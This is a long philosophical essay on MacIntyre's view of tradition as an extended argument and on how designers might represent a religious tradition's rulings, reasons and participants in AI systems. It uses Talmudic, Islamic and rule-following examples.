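# Traditions as ongoing arguments, and what it takes to represent one in an AI system

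## What it means to call a tradition an argument

Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025) was a Scottish-born moral philosopher, best known for *After Virtue* (1981). He held that people always reason from inside some tradition, and that a healthy tradition is an argument its members carry on for generations. They argue about particular cases, what counts as a good reason, and what the tradition is for. Developers now build AI systems that answer questions on a tradition's behalf, including chatbots that give religious rulings. If MacIntyre is right, such a system has to represent an argument, and how to do that is far from obvious.

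In Jewish law, households kindle lights on each of the eight nights of Hanukkah. Under the past ruling, they kindle one light on the first night and add one on each following night. An AI system could return that ruling, give the reasons scholars have offered for it, or take a case the ruling does not cover and reach a new judgement by the tradition's own standards. A system can do one of these and fail at the others.

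The Babylonian Talmud, a record of rabbinic discussion from roughly the third to the sixth century, contains the original dispute about the Hanukkah lights. The school of Shammai wanted eight lights on the first night and one fewer each night after. The school of Hillel wanted one light on the first night and one more each night after, and Jewish practice followed Hillel. Two later rabbis disagreed about the schools' reasons. One thought that Hillel's school was counting the days of the festival so far and Shammai's school was counting the days still to come. The other thought that Shammai's school was following the Temple offerings at Sukkot, when the number of bulls fell each day, while Hillel's school relied on the principle that in holy matters one should increase, not decrease.

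Suppose that on the third night a household has oil for only two lights. A single light satisfies the basic duty, and the rising number is an enhancement. If the lights count the days, two would be a miscount, which is a reason to light only one. If the point is never to go down, two looks better, because one would be fewer than the night before. The ruling alone doesn't settle the case, and the two reasons favor different answers, so someone has to decide which reason governs, or whether the question is still open. That decision draws on the tradition's standards of argument, meaning what its members treat as a good reason, a valid objection, a relevant authority and a settled question.

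### Practices and their goods

MacIntyre builds his account of tradition on a smaller unit, the practice. Chapter 14 of *After Virtue* defines a practice as a coherent and complex form of socially established cooperative activity. By trying to meet the activity's standards of excellence, participants realise goods internal to it. Over time this extends their powers and their idea of what they are aiming at. Chess and farming are practices, but tic-tac-toe and planting turnips are not. Physics, history, music and the making of family life also qualify, and rabbinic legal scholarship fits the definition comfortably.

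One of MacIntyre's examples of internal goods is European portrait painting. A successful portraitist could win fame, money, status and some influence at court. MacIntyre calls these external goods because people can get them in other ways, and because when one person has more of them, there is usually less for everyone else. Painters from Giotto to Rembrandt learned to let a face reveal the person its owner had become, and they could learn this only by painting portraits. That ability is an internal good, as is the kind of life a painter lives in pursuing it. When a painter achieves an internal good, everyone in the practice benefits.

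MacIntyre adds that people can recognise internal goods only through experience of the practice, so those without that experience are not competent to judge them. But he allows that someone who never paints can become competent by being willing to learn systematically what painters have to teach. This affects who could judge whether an AI system had represented a tradition correctly, since a tester who knows only the tradition's rulings may be unable to tell good reasoning from a fluent imitation of it.

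Beginners have to accept the authority of the best standards reached so far and admit that their own work falls short of them. But those standards have a history and remain open to criticism. The question of likeness did not arise in medieval images of saints. Fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters made likeness matter, and Rembrandt, as MacIntyre tells it, combined the two approaches into a kind of portrait that nobody had conceived before. Even an accurate description of good portraiture from any one of those periods would not have shown how the practice was developing.

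### The argument and its stages

People inherit practices through traditions. Chapter 15 of *After Virtue* defines a living tradition as "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", one that is partly about the goods that constitute the tradition. Later writers quote this definition most. Ramos, in *Tradition as "Bearer of Reason" in Alasdair MacIntyre's Moral Inquiry*, cites it to explain how a tradition can carry reason forward instead of obstructing it. In MacIntyre's examples, when a hospital or a university carries a tradition, a central part of its common life is a continuous argument about what good medicine is or what a university ought to be.

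He set this against a picture of tradition that he traced to Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and critic of the French Revolution. In that picture, tradition is settled wisdom, valuable because it spares people from having to reason and argue everything out afresh. It contrasts tradition with reason and stability with conflict, and MacIntyre thought both contrasts were muddled. He wrote that a tradition that becomes Burkean "is always dying or dead".

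McPherson, in *After Virtue and Conservatism*, calls this a caricature of Burke, and the quotations he gives show that his is the better reading. Burke was an early defender of contending political parties, and he thought that a state with no means of change had no means of preserving itself. He did distrust each person's private stock of reason, which he thought small beside "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages".

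Even after this correction, Burke and MacIntyre still differ, and a passage that McPherson himself quotes is evidence of this. Burke praises thinkers who look for the latent wisdom in an inherited belief. They seldom fail to find it, he says, and they then keep the belief together with its reason. In the kind of argument MacIntyre describes, people who look for the reason may find grounds for changing the belief. An AI system that returned past rulings with their supporting reasons would satisfy Burke's thinkers fairly well. On MacIntyre's account, it would also need to make new judgements, including the judgement that an old ruling was a mistake.

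In chapter 18 of *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre describes three stages through which a tradition can change and still remain the same tradition. Every tradition begins with the beliefs, institutions and texts that some community happens to have. At this stage, as the philosophy blog Transcendental Enquiries (2007) summarises it, nobody has yet questioned the authoritative voices. In the second stage, members notice that something is wrong but have no remedy. The authoritative texts may turn out to bear incompatible readings, or, as the essay *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* points out, contact with another tradition may open up possibilities that members cannot yet evaluate. In the third stage, members reformulate their beliefs to repair the faults. How well they do this depends on their skill and inventiveness, and at the very least they have to reinterpret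 their authorities. MacIntyre requires some core of shared belief to survive each break, since otherwise the changes would not belong to a single tradition.

These repairs can extend to a tradition's methods of reasoning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, a person's rationality is "tradition-constituted" in so far as she learned from her community how to judge true and false, good and evil. It becomes "tradition-constitutive" when she finds a better way of handling some problem and later generations take it up. Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, stresses that on this view nobody has a neutral standpoint outside all traditions from which to certify the new method. Its justification has to come from the tradition's history. In a passage that Mars Hill Audio reprints, MacIntyre holds that standards gain their authority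 by overcoming the limitations and remedying the defects of earlier standards in the same tradition. Some critics call this relativism. MacIntyre gives a separate account of the "epistemological crisis", in which a tradition's methods stop working altogether.

If so, a designer who encodes only a tradition's current standards leaves out the reasons for them. Even if the standards are all correct, the system could not explain why they replaced the older ones or recognise when the old defect was returning.

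### Keeping the losing side

Jonathan Sacks, later Chief Rabbi of the United Kingdom, adopted MacIntyre's definition in his first writings, according to Rynhold (2025) in *Alasdair MacIntyre*. Rynhold thinks rabbinic debate is the best illustration of it. The Hanukkah dispute suggests why. Shammai's school lost, so Jewish households do not light eight lamps on the first night, but students of the Talmud still learn the school's opinion and two explanations of it.

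In the Mishnah, the collection of law from about 200 CE on which the Talmud comments, the rabbis discuss why anyone should record a minority opinion when the law follows the majority. One answer is that a later court may find the minority view persuasive and rely on it. Rabbi Judah answers instead that if someone claims to have received a contrary teaching, others can tell him that he heard the rejected view. The editors of the Mishnah preserved both answers. This disagreement about why arguments should be recorded is very close to what MacIntyre meant by an argument over a tradition's own goods.

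In another Talmudic story, a heavenly voice declares the words of both schools to be the words of the living God, then gives the law to Hillel. The Talmud explains that Hillel's school was kind and modest, and taught Shammai's opinions as well as its own, even putting Shammai's first. Here a school earns its authority partly by stating the other side's case fairly. A designer who deleted Shammai's eight lights as obsolete data would lose both an opinion that a later court might want and the evidence for how this tradition decides whom to follow.

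Much of such an argument may not be in the texts. Waggish's *Alasdair MacIntyre on Tradition*, a blog commentary on the Burke passage, reads MacIntyre as meaning that the participants argue mostly through their conflicting conduct, and only secondarily in explicit disputes over definitions. On this reading, a tradition ossifies once people try to codify what had been implicit, though the commentary allows for exceptions. The rabbis look like a strong counterexample, since they wrote down their disputes for many centuries and kept having them. The point about conduct is harder to dismiss. The Talmud mentions two elders in Sidon, one of whom lit his lamps by Shammai's count and the other by Hillel's. They disagreed through what they did each evening, and a modern reader or a machine has access to that disagreement only because somebody reported it.

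### Traditions as lists of values

Some AI researchers have represented traditions in much less detail. To find out which moral outlook language models rely on when they justify their advice, Kucuk and Kocyigit (2023), in *Western, Religious or Spiritual*, sorted moral thought into a Western, an Abrahamic and a "Spiritualist/Mystic" tradition. With help from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, they drew up 23 one-line principles: seven Abrahamic (divine command, family values, repentance), eight Western (autonomy, human rights, utility) and eight spiritual (detachment, harmony with nature).

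In their first experiment, they gave several models 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to keep a friend's information confidential, then learns something that could harm the friend's health if it stays secret. For each dilemma, the models had to recommend an action and pick the principles behind their advice. The models chose Western principles about 75 per cent of the time across versions of the test, some of which hid the traditions' names or shuffled the principles.

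The second experiment tested consistency. Kucuk and Kocyigit took actions that were plainly immoral or morally grey, added a justification such as "because of a divine command", and asked whether the action was now acceptable. Two GPT-3.5 models said yes more often when the justification was Abrahamic. Llama 2 and Mistral, two models with openly available weights, said yes more often when it was Western, and GPT-4's answers hardly changed. The researchers speculated that training had made the GPT-3.5 models too deferential towards religion. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The study's way of representing a tradition is still worth examining because it is a natural first approach.

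Kucuk and Kocyigit used the lists as a probe, and they acknowledged that the three categories overlap and that each covers a good deal of internal variety. The lists may be adequate for that purpose, but they leave out nearly everything that makes up a tradition in MacIntyre's sense. Compassion, for example, appears on all three lists, and justice on two, so the traditions must differ in other ways, perhaps in what may override compassion or in who has the authority to settle the question. The Western list places consequentialism next to duty simply as two things that Westerners value, although moral philosophers have argued for more than two centuries over which should give way to the other.

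The first Abrahamic entry states that morality is based on God's commands or revelations, a view believers have long disputed among themselves. According to Ramos, MacIntyre argued in 1967 that if God's commands are to be more than fiats, they must have a point that people can see independently of their being commanded. MacIntyre credited medieval theologians, above all Aquinas, with understanding this, and blamed certain Protestants and the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, for losing it. The same dispute casts doubt on the second experiment. A learned Jew, Christian or Muslim faced with someone who organises animal fights "because of a divine command" would want to know where God had commanded this and who said so. That is probably the first challenge a member of the tradition would raise, but the experiment had no place for it.

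The list also doesn't help anyone weigh one principle against another. In the confidentiality case, it offers both honesty and respect for life but no way to choose between them. MacIntyre thought that people showed a good sense of their tradition less by knowing general maxims than by judging which of them to apply in a particular situation, and how, but the list contains only maxims. It does not meet even the easiest of the three targets, since it contains no rulings that would tell someone how many lights to kindle.

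### What a designer has to work with

A language model is a large neural network. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. Further training on smaller, chosen sets of text, called fine-tuning, shapes how it responds to questions. Developers can encode a tradition in such a system, or in a more conventional program, in three broad ways. They can write rules, such as "on night *n*, kindle *n* lights", either as program code or as instructions that the model receives with each question. They can store cases, so that the system compares a new case with old ones, or looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers (called retrieval). Or they can train the model on the tradition's own writings, which spreads what it learns across billions of numbers.

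Rules are the easiest to inspect, but they cover only what someone managed to state. Stored cases can include reasons and dissents if whoever compiled them kept those in, and the system then needs a way to tell which old case resembles the new one. Training may capture standards that no one has written down, or little more than the tradition's turns of phrase, and the two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Many working systems mix these methods. The choice of method does not determine what the system represents. A model trained on the entire Talmud might still return only rulings, while a short hand-written program could, at least in principle, set out both explanations of Hillel's count and work through what each implies for the household with oil for two lights.

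## Deciding whose argument to represent

Before choosing between rules, stored cases and training, a designer has to decide who counts as a participant in the tradition. Scholars are a small minority in any large tradition, but they are the easy choice because they argue explicitly and write their arguments down. Everyone else keeps the tradition's festivals, cooks its food, brings up children in it and sometimes goes to its courts, and few of these people record their reasons.

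Critics charge MacIntyre's definition of a tradition with intellectualist bias. Anyone who looks for a tradition's arguments will tend to find the people who argue for a living, and may then mistake their part of the tradition for all of it. The critics start from different positions and would correct the bias in different ways.

### Religion as people live it

The historian Robert Orsi became known for a study of Italian Harlem, where Catholic immigrants and their children walked behind a statue of the Madonna every July, some of them barefoot. Catechisms would explain very little of what the day meant to them. Orsi's work belongs to the study of "lived religion". According to *Living the Faiths* (2023), a Baylor University course document, the field grew out of close observation of particular congregations from the 1970s onward. Researchers kept finding conduct and beliefs that didn't fit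 official definitions well, and they became more interested in what believers did than in whether they accepted a doctrine. The sociologist Meredith McGuire, in *Lived Religion* (2008), paid special attention to the body and looked for religion in cooking, gardening and healing.

In *Is the Study of Lived Religion Irrelevant*, Orsi (2003) uses the example of a suicide bomber to raise an obvious objection to such work. His own approach might reveal the fears and hopes of a handful of people, while a study of martyrdom or the doctrine of heaven would produce more widely useful knowledge. Orsi still defended the local work. A designer will be drawn to the objection because doctrine, unlike the fears of a handful of people, comes in convenient documents.

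Some customs have no source in canonical texts. Religious Worlds of New York, a summer institute for schoolteachers, gives the example of American Jews who put an orange on the seder plate, the dish of symbolic foods at the Passover meal. Susannah Heschel, a scholar of Jewish studies, began the custom in the 1980s as a gesture of solidarity with lesbian and gay Jews. A different story then spread, in which a man told her that a woman belonged at the front of a synagogue no more than an orange belonged on the seder plate. In both accounts, the orange is part of a dispute about who belongs, which families carry on at the dinner table.

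This correction can go too far, though. Ammerman (2016), in *Lived Religion as an Emerging Field*, reviewed 64 journal articles and found that researchers had defined the field largely by what they left out, studying laity and neglecting clergy. This departed from the original aim, which she told the Boisi Center was to look at what people do as well as what they believe. Hughes and McCutcheon, in *Lived Religion*, raise a further difficulty, drawing on the historian Joan Wallach Scott, who objected to treating experience as the foundation of scholarship. People learn the terms they use to describe their experience, and a believer may well have learned hers from a priest. A designer who replaced the scholars' books with interviews would again represent only part of the tradition, and the interviews would still reflect the scholars' influence.

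### Knowing how to go on

Michael Oakeshott (1901–1990), an English political philosopher, had a more general reason for distrusting explicit argument. In "Rationalism in Politics" he separated technical knowledge, which fits into a book of rules, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use. Someone who could already cook wrote the cookery book, and it is not much help to a reader who has never been in a kitchen. He took the same view of political principles, which people abridge from a way of doing things that they already have. (How much of this tacit knowledge anyone can state is a separate problem.)

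On Oakeshott's account, people change a tradition by pursuing its "intimations": they notice where their arrangements already point and adjust them. He thought the good reason for giving women the vote was that English law had already admitted them to most other parts of public life, which made their exclusion incoherent, and that appeals to natural right were irrelevant. The chapter *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry*, in *The Limits of Liberalism*, objects that a morality based only on intimations and coherence has trouble avoiding relativism, and adds that Oakeshott, unlike MacIntyre, had no interest in judging between traditions.

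Oakeshott's own example seems to show the limits of his case better than the charge of relativism does. "You have already granted this, so you should grant that" is an argument, and somebody had to make it to people who saw no incoherence. Oakeshott gives good grounds for thinking that reasons can exist in a society's arrangements before anyone states them, but weaker grounds for thinking that a tradition can do without people who state them.

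### Ahmed and the wine jug

The Mughal emperor Jahangir, who died in 1627, owned a white jade wine jug with an inscription on its lip that opens "God is Most Great". Muslim jurists have almost universally forbidden alcohol. In *What Is Islam?*, the historian Shahab Ahmed argued that the jug is Islamic, and that a concept of Islam too narrow to make sense of it needs replacing. Jaffer (2021) explains in a review of the book, also titled *What is Islam?*, that the jug belongs to one of six cases from the lands between the Balkans and Bengal, from about 1350 to 1850. The others include philosophers, figural painters, Sufi mystics who claimed the law no longer bound them, and the poet Hafiz, who praised wine and mocked ritual piety. Ahmed blamed both Western analysts and modern Muslims for a "legal-supremacist" habit of treating the law as Islam proper.

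Ahmed's complaint differs from Orsi's, because most of the people Ahmed wanted to bring back could read. Bielenberg, on a personal blog, quotes him as saying that the admirers of wine were above all the "social and political elites" who also maintained the legal institutions. Andani (2016), in the review *What Is Islam?*, describes how much Ahmed's scheme depends on a hierarchy between an elite who know higher truths and the commoners below them. Andani also objects that Ahmed left out Shi'i Islam as marginal, after protesting when others called philosophy marginal. Ahmed shows that a tradition's literate members form several groups with different concerns, and that a library of law books represents only one of them. His account is less help in representing people who could not read, though many of them may have known Hafiz's poetry from hearing it.

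Including everything also causes problems. Ahmed held that contradiction is built into Islam, and Dagli (2024), in *Islam as One Thing, Anything, or Nothing*, replies that such a concept could not rule out "We are Muslim gamblers". Dagli adds that many of the contradictions are only apparent. For example, a poet who never drinks but uses wine as a symbol for the love of God does not contradict the ban on drinking. This seems right. A designer who gave the wine jug and the jurists equal standing would leave the system with no grounds for telling a user that drinking is wrong, though leaving out the poets would make it misread a good deal of Muslim literature.

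### What MacIntyre and Asad can say in reply

MacIntyre called the argument "socially embodied", and his background gave him personal reasons to mean it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of one of the two cultures that formed him, a Gaelic oral culture of "farmers and fishermen, poets and storytellers". In his 1992 essay "Plain Persons and Moral Philosophy", he argued that ordinary people already ask what their good is and answer by how they order their lives, and that philosophers ask the same question more explicitly. Maletta (2025), in *MacIntyre and the Conflicts of Corporate Modernity*, finds a similar view in MacIntyre's last major book, that people rely on unstated moral precepts whenever they reason well within their practices, and that families, schools, religious communities and workplaces educate their desires.

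MacIntyre also thought that plain persons were already Aristotelians to a considerable degree. This conclusion is a little convenient, since he was an Aristotelian himself. A designer could make the same mistake by reading the scholars' theory into everyone else's conduct and then counting that conduct as independent support for the theory.

The anthropologist Talal Asad has a better reply. In *The Idea of an Anthropology of Islam* (1986), he calls Islam a "discursive tradition" and acknowledges a debt to *After Virtue*. He uses "tradition" to mean, roughly, the discourses through which people teach one another the correct form and purpose of an established practice. He was writing against Ernest Gellner and others, who had divided Islam into a scriptural religion of the towns and a religion of saints and ritual in the countryside. Asad thought that country people also had a model of correct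 practice, which they might have learned from a scholar, a preacher, a Sufi teacher or "an untutored parent". The Political Theology Network's *Pious Disjuncture and the Discursive Condition* reads this as a correction to anthropologists who thought that people with writing were more aware of their own civilisation.

For Asad, argument includes the ordinary work of winning someone over. Suppose a boy asks his mother why he must wash before prayer when he had a bath an hour ago. She has to explain what the washing is for, and try again if he still doubts it. Asad suggests that people overlook such exchanges because the word "argument" makes them think of formal debate. Unlike Ahmed, he also sets a limit by holding that much of what Muslims say and do does not belong to an Islamic discursive tradition. Ahmed objected that the emphasis on correct practice marginalizes exploratory work such as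 Sufi poetry. Jaffer finds that criticism overdone, given how close the two men's approaches are, but a designer who looked only for instruction could easily miss the poems.

### Arguing, or only acting?

Asad's reply works only if ordinary members give and take reasons. Three examples of drinkers help to test this. Ahmed's book opens at a dinner party in Princeton, where a visiting professor asks a guest who is drinking wine whether he considers himself a Muslim. The guest answers that his family have been Muslims for a thousand years and have always drunk wine. Dagli complains that this only reports what the family does and gives no reason for it. That is a little harsh, since the guest does appeal to long family custom, but he doesn't say why the custom should count against the jurists.

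Tamimi Arab (2022), in *Can Muslims Drink?*, reports that Ammar, an Iranian exile in the Netherlands, prays regularly and accepts that his drinking breaks Islamic law, but denies that it is a moral failure. He admires physician-philosophers such as Nasir al-Din Tusi, who in the thirteenth century wrote a chapter on the manners of wine drinking. A jurist could dispute both Ammar's distinction between law and morality and Tusi's authority on the matter, and the jurist and Ammar would be arguing within the same tradition.

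The third drinker, Irfan Ahmad, had one beer. In *Drinking Secularism* (2024), a long attack on Ahmed's book, he recalls a friend taking him to a pub in Bombay and assuring him that there was nothing wrong with just tasting beer. Ahmad felt awful afterwards because he had gone against what his parents and his madrasa had taught him. The friend had come to regard religion as a mere convention. Both drank, so a record of who drank what would group them together, but only Ahmad judged his drinking by the tradition's standards.

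These cases suggest a workable test. People are taking part in the argument if they would treat some challenge from within the tradition as relevant and respond by giving a reason, correcting themselves or questioning the challenger's authority. Few people do this all the time. Conduct alone rarely shows whether they would respond this way, so someone has to ask them or find a record of someone doing so.

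Dagli also objects to Asad's claim that orthodoxy is a relationship of power to truth. He takes Asad to mean that power produces the ideas, which would leave no real difference between persuading people and controlling them. Ahmad reads Asad's "power" as broad enough to include the ability to persuade. Asad's wording supports this reading, since he speaks of using the force of reason to obtain someone's *willing* performance. Still, a designer has to keep track of the difference between persuasion and control. A mother who explains the washing and a mother who threatens a slap may produce the same habit, but only the first has passed on a reason that a system could represent.

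### Whether the scholars govern the rest

Asad's essay gives a strong reason to doubt that the scholars' argument settles what other people do. If it did, the scholars' books would be enough, even if everyone argues. Asad holds that religious law has never governed more than a fragment of social life in any Muslim society, and that modern states regulate their citizens far more closely.

Some scholarly disputes hardly reach ordinary believers. Ahmed's other book concerns a story in which Muhammad mistakes words suggested by Satan for revelation. Ahmed says that for the last two hundred years a Muslim has had to believe this never happened. Irfan Ahmad, who did ethnographic research on Islamic schooling in India, found no evidence of such a requirement there and says the average Muslim has never heard of the incident. Because the dispute appears often in the literature, a model trained on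 that literature could easily treat it as a central point of faith.

Ordinary people also influence scholars. The Talmud tells of a Passover eve that fell on the Sabbath, when people needed knives to slaughter their lambs but could not carry them in the ordinary way. Hillel had forgotten the law, so he told his questioners to leave it to the people. The next day they arrived with the knives stuck in the lambs' wool or between the goats' horns, and when Hillel saw this, he remembered the ruling his teachers had given him. The people's practice had preserved the ruling, but it took a scholar to recognise it as law.

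The bat mitzvah, a coming-of-age ceremony for girls, is a modern case. American families were already holding it when Moshe Feinstein, a leading Orthodox authority, ruled in the 1950s that they could celebrate at home but not hold the ceremony in a synagogue. Yechiel Weinberg later defended the celebration, partly because leaving girls out would hurt them. Scholars settled the question for many Orthodox families, but it was families who had raised it by holding the ceremony. How far scholars govern practice therefore varies by topic, and a designer has to find out for each one.

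### Choosing participants and sources

A reasonable procedure is to list the kinds of people who take part, find out what records each kind leaves, and then estimate what a collection of texts would overrepresent. For the second step, it helps to ask, as Asad does, what people thought worth recording about other people's beliefs, who recorded it, and why. Medieval Christian handbooks for confessors contain impressive catalogues of pagan customs because priests needed them when hearing the confessions of new converts. Asad finds no parallel in Muslim societies, which had no institution that required such lists. We can learn something about those institutions from the lack of lists, but very little about how many unorthodox customs there were.

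Suppose a designer wants a system to answer questions about alcohol for Muslims in India. The table sets out the main participants.

| Participants | What they add | Evidence they leave | What a text corpus would distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurists, Sunni and Shi'i | Rulings, reasons, disputes over which drinks count as intoxicating | Manuals, commentaries, legal opinions | Much-copied books count many times; disputed points crowd out agreed ones |
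| Judges and litigants | How rulings work in a real quarrel | Court records, where they survive | Only trouble that reached a court appears |
| Preachers and Sufi teachers | Instruction, warnings, inward meanings | Sermons, letters, recorded conversations | Famous teachers stand in for local ones |
| Poets and philosophers | Wine as symbol, pleasure or provocation | Poems, treatises | Verses appear without the occasions on which people recited them |
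| Rulers and courtiers | Drinking presented in Islamic terms | Memoirs, paintings, cups and jugs | Rich men's habits look typical; objects drop out |
| Parents and households | First teaching, example, shame | Very little; interviews and ethnographies | Nearly absent, or present only when a scholar condemns them |
| Online preachers and reformers | New answers and new claims to authority | Websites, videos, posts | The most prolific look the most authoritative |

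The last row is growing. The Berkley Center's *Who Speaks for Islam?* describes how mass education, digital technology and migration have broken up older hierarchies and brought in new competitors for religious authority. A corpus will also contain people who belong in no row, such as Sir William Muir, a nineteenth-century colonial official and Christian missionary. By one account that Irfan Ahmad cites, the name "Satanic verses" comes from Muir, while Muslims called the episode the story of the cranes. A model trained mainly on English text would probably learn Muir's name for it first.

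Counting people as participants does not give them equal authority. Most Indian Muslims would ask a jurist, not Jahangir, whether they may drink alcohol. The tradition has its own standards for who may settle which question, and the designer should record those along with the list of participants. Jurists, for instance, grade acts as required, recommended, indifferent, discouraged or forbidden, and Ahmad criticises Ahmed for reducing that scale to Islamic and un-Islamic. Where there are few texts, someone has to ask people about their practices and preferably challenge them, because a report of what a family does will not show how its members would defend it.

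A narrower choice can be sound if the designer is open about it. IslamicLegalBench, a test of language models that draws on 38 legal books, can reasonably represent the jurists' argument but not everybody's. Asad thought that a universally acceptable account of a living tradition was impossible, which is a good reason to publish a list of whose arguments are included, so that the people left out can object.

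A mistake at this stage is hard to catch later, because designers tend to draw their tests from the same sources as their system. A system built only on Islamic law books could correctly answer every question a panel of jurists set for it, then tell a woman who asks about her grandmother's favourite line of Hafiz about wine that her grandmother was condoning a sin. One built on everything Muslims have written about wine might explain the line well but be unable to say whether she may drink. A system built only on scholars' writings would also lag behind changes in practice. In 1950, a Jewish version would have had little to say about the bat mitzvah because Feinstein had not yet ruled on it, though girls had been having them for years.

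## How far standards of argument can be written down

After choosing whose argument to represent, a designer must find out how much of what those people know about arguing can be written down. A scholar can usually explain a ruling and often the reason for it. If asked why that reason outweighs another, or why a new case resembles an old one, she gives shorter and shorter explanations, until she can only say that anyone with the training would see it.

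Lewis Carroll, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Michael Polanyi each gave a reason to think that written standards of argument will always leave something out. Each argument proves something narrower, and even together they don't show that no machine could acquire a tradition's way of reasoning.

### The Tortoise's notebook

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue of 1895, has Achilles write down a piece of Euclid:

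- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts the premises A and B but not the conclusion Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it by logic. Achilles asks him to grant a further claim, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C once Achilles has written it in his notebook, but still doesn't accept Z. The Tortoise says he would also need to grant D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. After granting D, he needs E. Some months later, Achilles has written a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

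Each addition fails for the same reason. C links Z to A and B, but once C is in the notebook there are three premises, and nothing in the notebook links Z to all three. The Tortoise has to take a step, but Achilles keeps writing it down as one more thing to believe. According to Abeles and Moktefi's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017), nobody replied to Carroll's paper in his lifetime. Philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

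Suppose a database contains the sentences "Islamic law forbids intoxicating drinks" and "this drink intoxicates". It can't produce a verdict on the drink without a procedure that derives a third sentence from those two, and adding more sentences won't help. So Carroll's regress shows that a system made only of stated premises can't draw conclusions. Hardly anyone builds such a system, since even old-fashioned rule-based programs have separate code that applies their rules. The regress doesn't count against language models either, because they learned to draw conclusions by training on text in which people did so, mostly without stating a rule. How reliably they do this has to be tested by experiment.

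Rules of inference can be stated despite the regress, since C states one. Writing such a rule down is often worthwhile in a living tradition, because members may dispute the step. The Zahiris, a medieval school of Islamic law, accepted the same scripture as other jurists but rejected analogical extension, which applies the ruling in a known case to a new case that shares the reason for the ruling. They could agree that two cases shared a feature and still refuse to apply the ruling from one to the other (the textbook example is a rule about trading six commodities). Unlike the Tortoise, they gave reasons for refusing. A designer should therefore record contested steps as explicit claims, with the names of those who reject them, and build only the steps that everyone accepts into the system's inference procedure.

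### Plus and quus

Even a rule that everyone accepts may not settle what to do next. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a teacher training a pupil to write number series. Given the order "+2", the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8, and the teacher checks his work up to 1000. Then the pupil continues 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because they all fit what the pupil took the order to mean, which was to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on. The teacher could explain the order more fully, but the pupil might take the explanation in an unexpected way too.

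The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a sharper puzzle in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out in detail. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57; otherwise *x* quus *y* = 5.

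| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

All your past answers fit both functions. If you meant quus and want to keep using the word the same way, you should now answer 5. Kripke grants that the suggestion is crazy, but he asks what fact about you makes it false and finds that the obvious candidates fail. Your past examples don't rule out quus, since there were only finitely many. A general instruction, such as counting two heaps together, doesn't rule it out, because the sceptic can ask what you meant by "counting". Your disposition to answer 125 doesn't help either, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those. Kripke also thinks a disposition shows at most what you would answer, which may differ from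 what you ought to answer.

Kripke presented Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him and did not endorse it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* makes clear. The argument concludes that there is no fact about which function you meant. A designer can set that conclusion aside and worry about a weaker claim about evidence, which is that any finite record of past rulings fits many rules that give different answers in the next case.

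Many different rules can fit the same record of rulings. Suppose jurists agreed that only five yes-or-no features of a drink could affect whether it was lawful. There would be 2⁵ = 32 kinds of drink. A complete rule has to permit or forbid each kind, so there would be 2³² possible rules, about 4.3 billion. Rulings on twenty different kinds would leave 2¹² = 4,096 rules that fit the whole record. For any kind the jurists had not yet ruled on, exactly 2,048 of these rules would permit it and 2,048 would forbid it. Further rulings on other kinds would reduce the number of rules but leave the split even.

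Most of those rules are as silly as quus, and nobody would consider them. The two explanations of Hillel's count are both sensible, and they lead to different practices only in an unusual case, such as the household with oil for two lights. Someone could watch a family through any number of ordinary festivals without learning which reason it was following.

### Why people go on in the same way

John McDowell, one of Kripke's best-known critics, thinks the sceptic's puzzle rests on a mistake that Wittgenstein had already identified. Section 201 of the *Investigations* states the paradox that any action can be made to agree with a rule, then calls it a misunderstanding. The mistake is to assume that understanding a rule always requires interpreting it. An interpretation, in Wittgenstein's sense, only replaces one expression of the rule with another, which must be understood in turn. Each interpretation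 would therefore need another, just as each entry in Achilles's notebook did. Wittgenstein concludes that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". A walker follows a signpost without a theory of signposts in mind, because she learned to go by them in a place where people regularly do.

This seems a good reply to the claim that nobody means anything, since the argument for that claim assumes that every interpretation needs another. It helps a designer much less. McDowell can say that a person with the usual training simply goes on to 125, but different training, or a different sort of creature given the same training, might have produced 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a related complaint, that philosophers who take this view still need to explain how someone's understanding of a rule guides her.

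Wittgenstein begins to explain why people converge. One reason is that they share natural reactions. He compares the wayward pupil to a person who, when someone points, looks from the fingertip back towards the wrist. Another reason is teaching. The teacher gives examples, lets the pupil try, and responds with agreement, rejection, expectation or encouragement. The third is custom, since a signpost guides people only where they have a settled use for signposts. He also remarks that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule, and that people who communicate must agree in many of their judgements as well as in their definitions.

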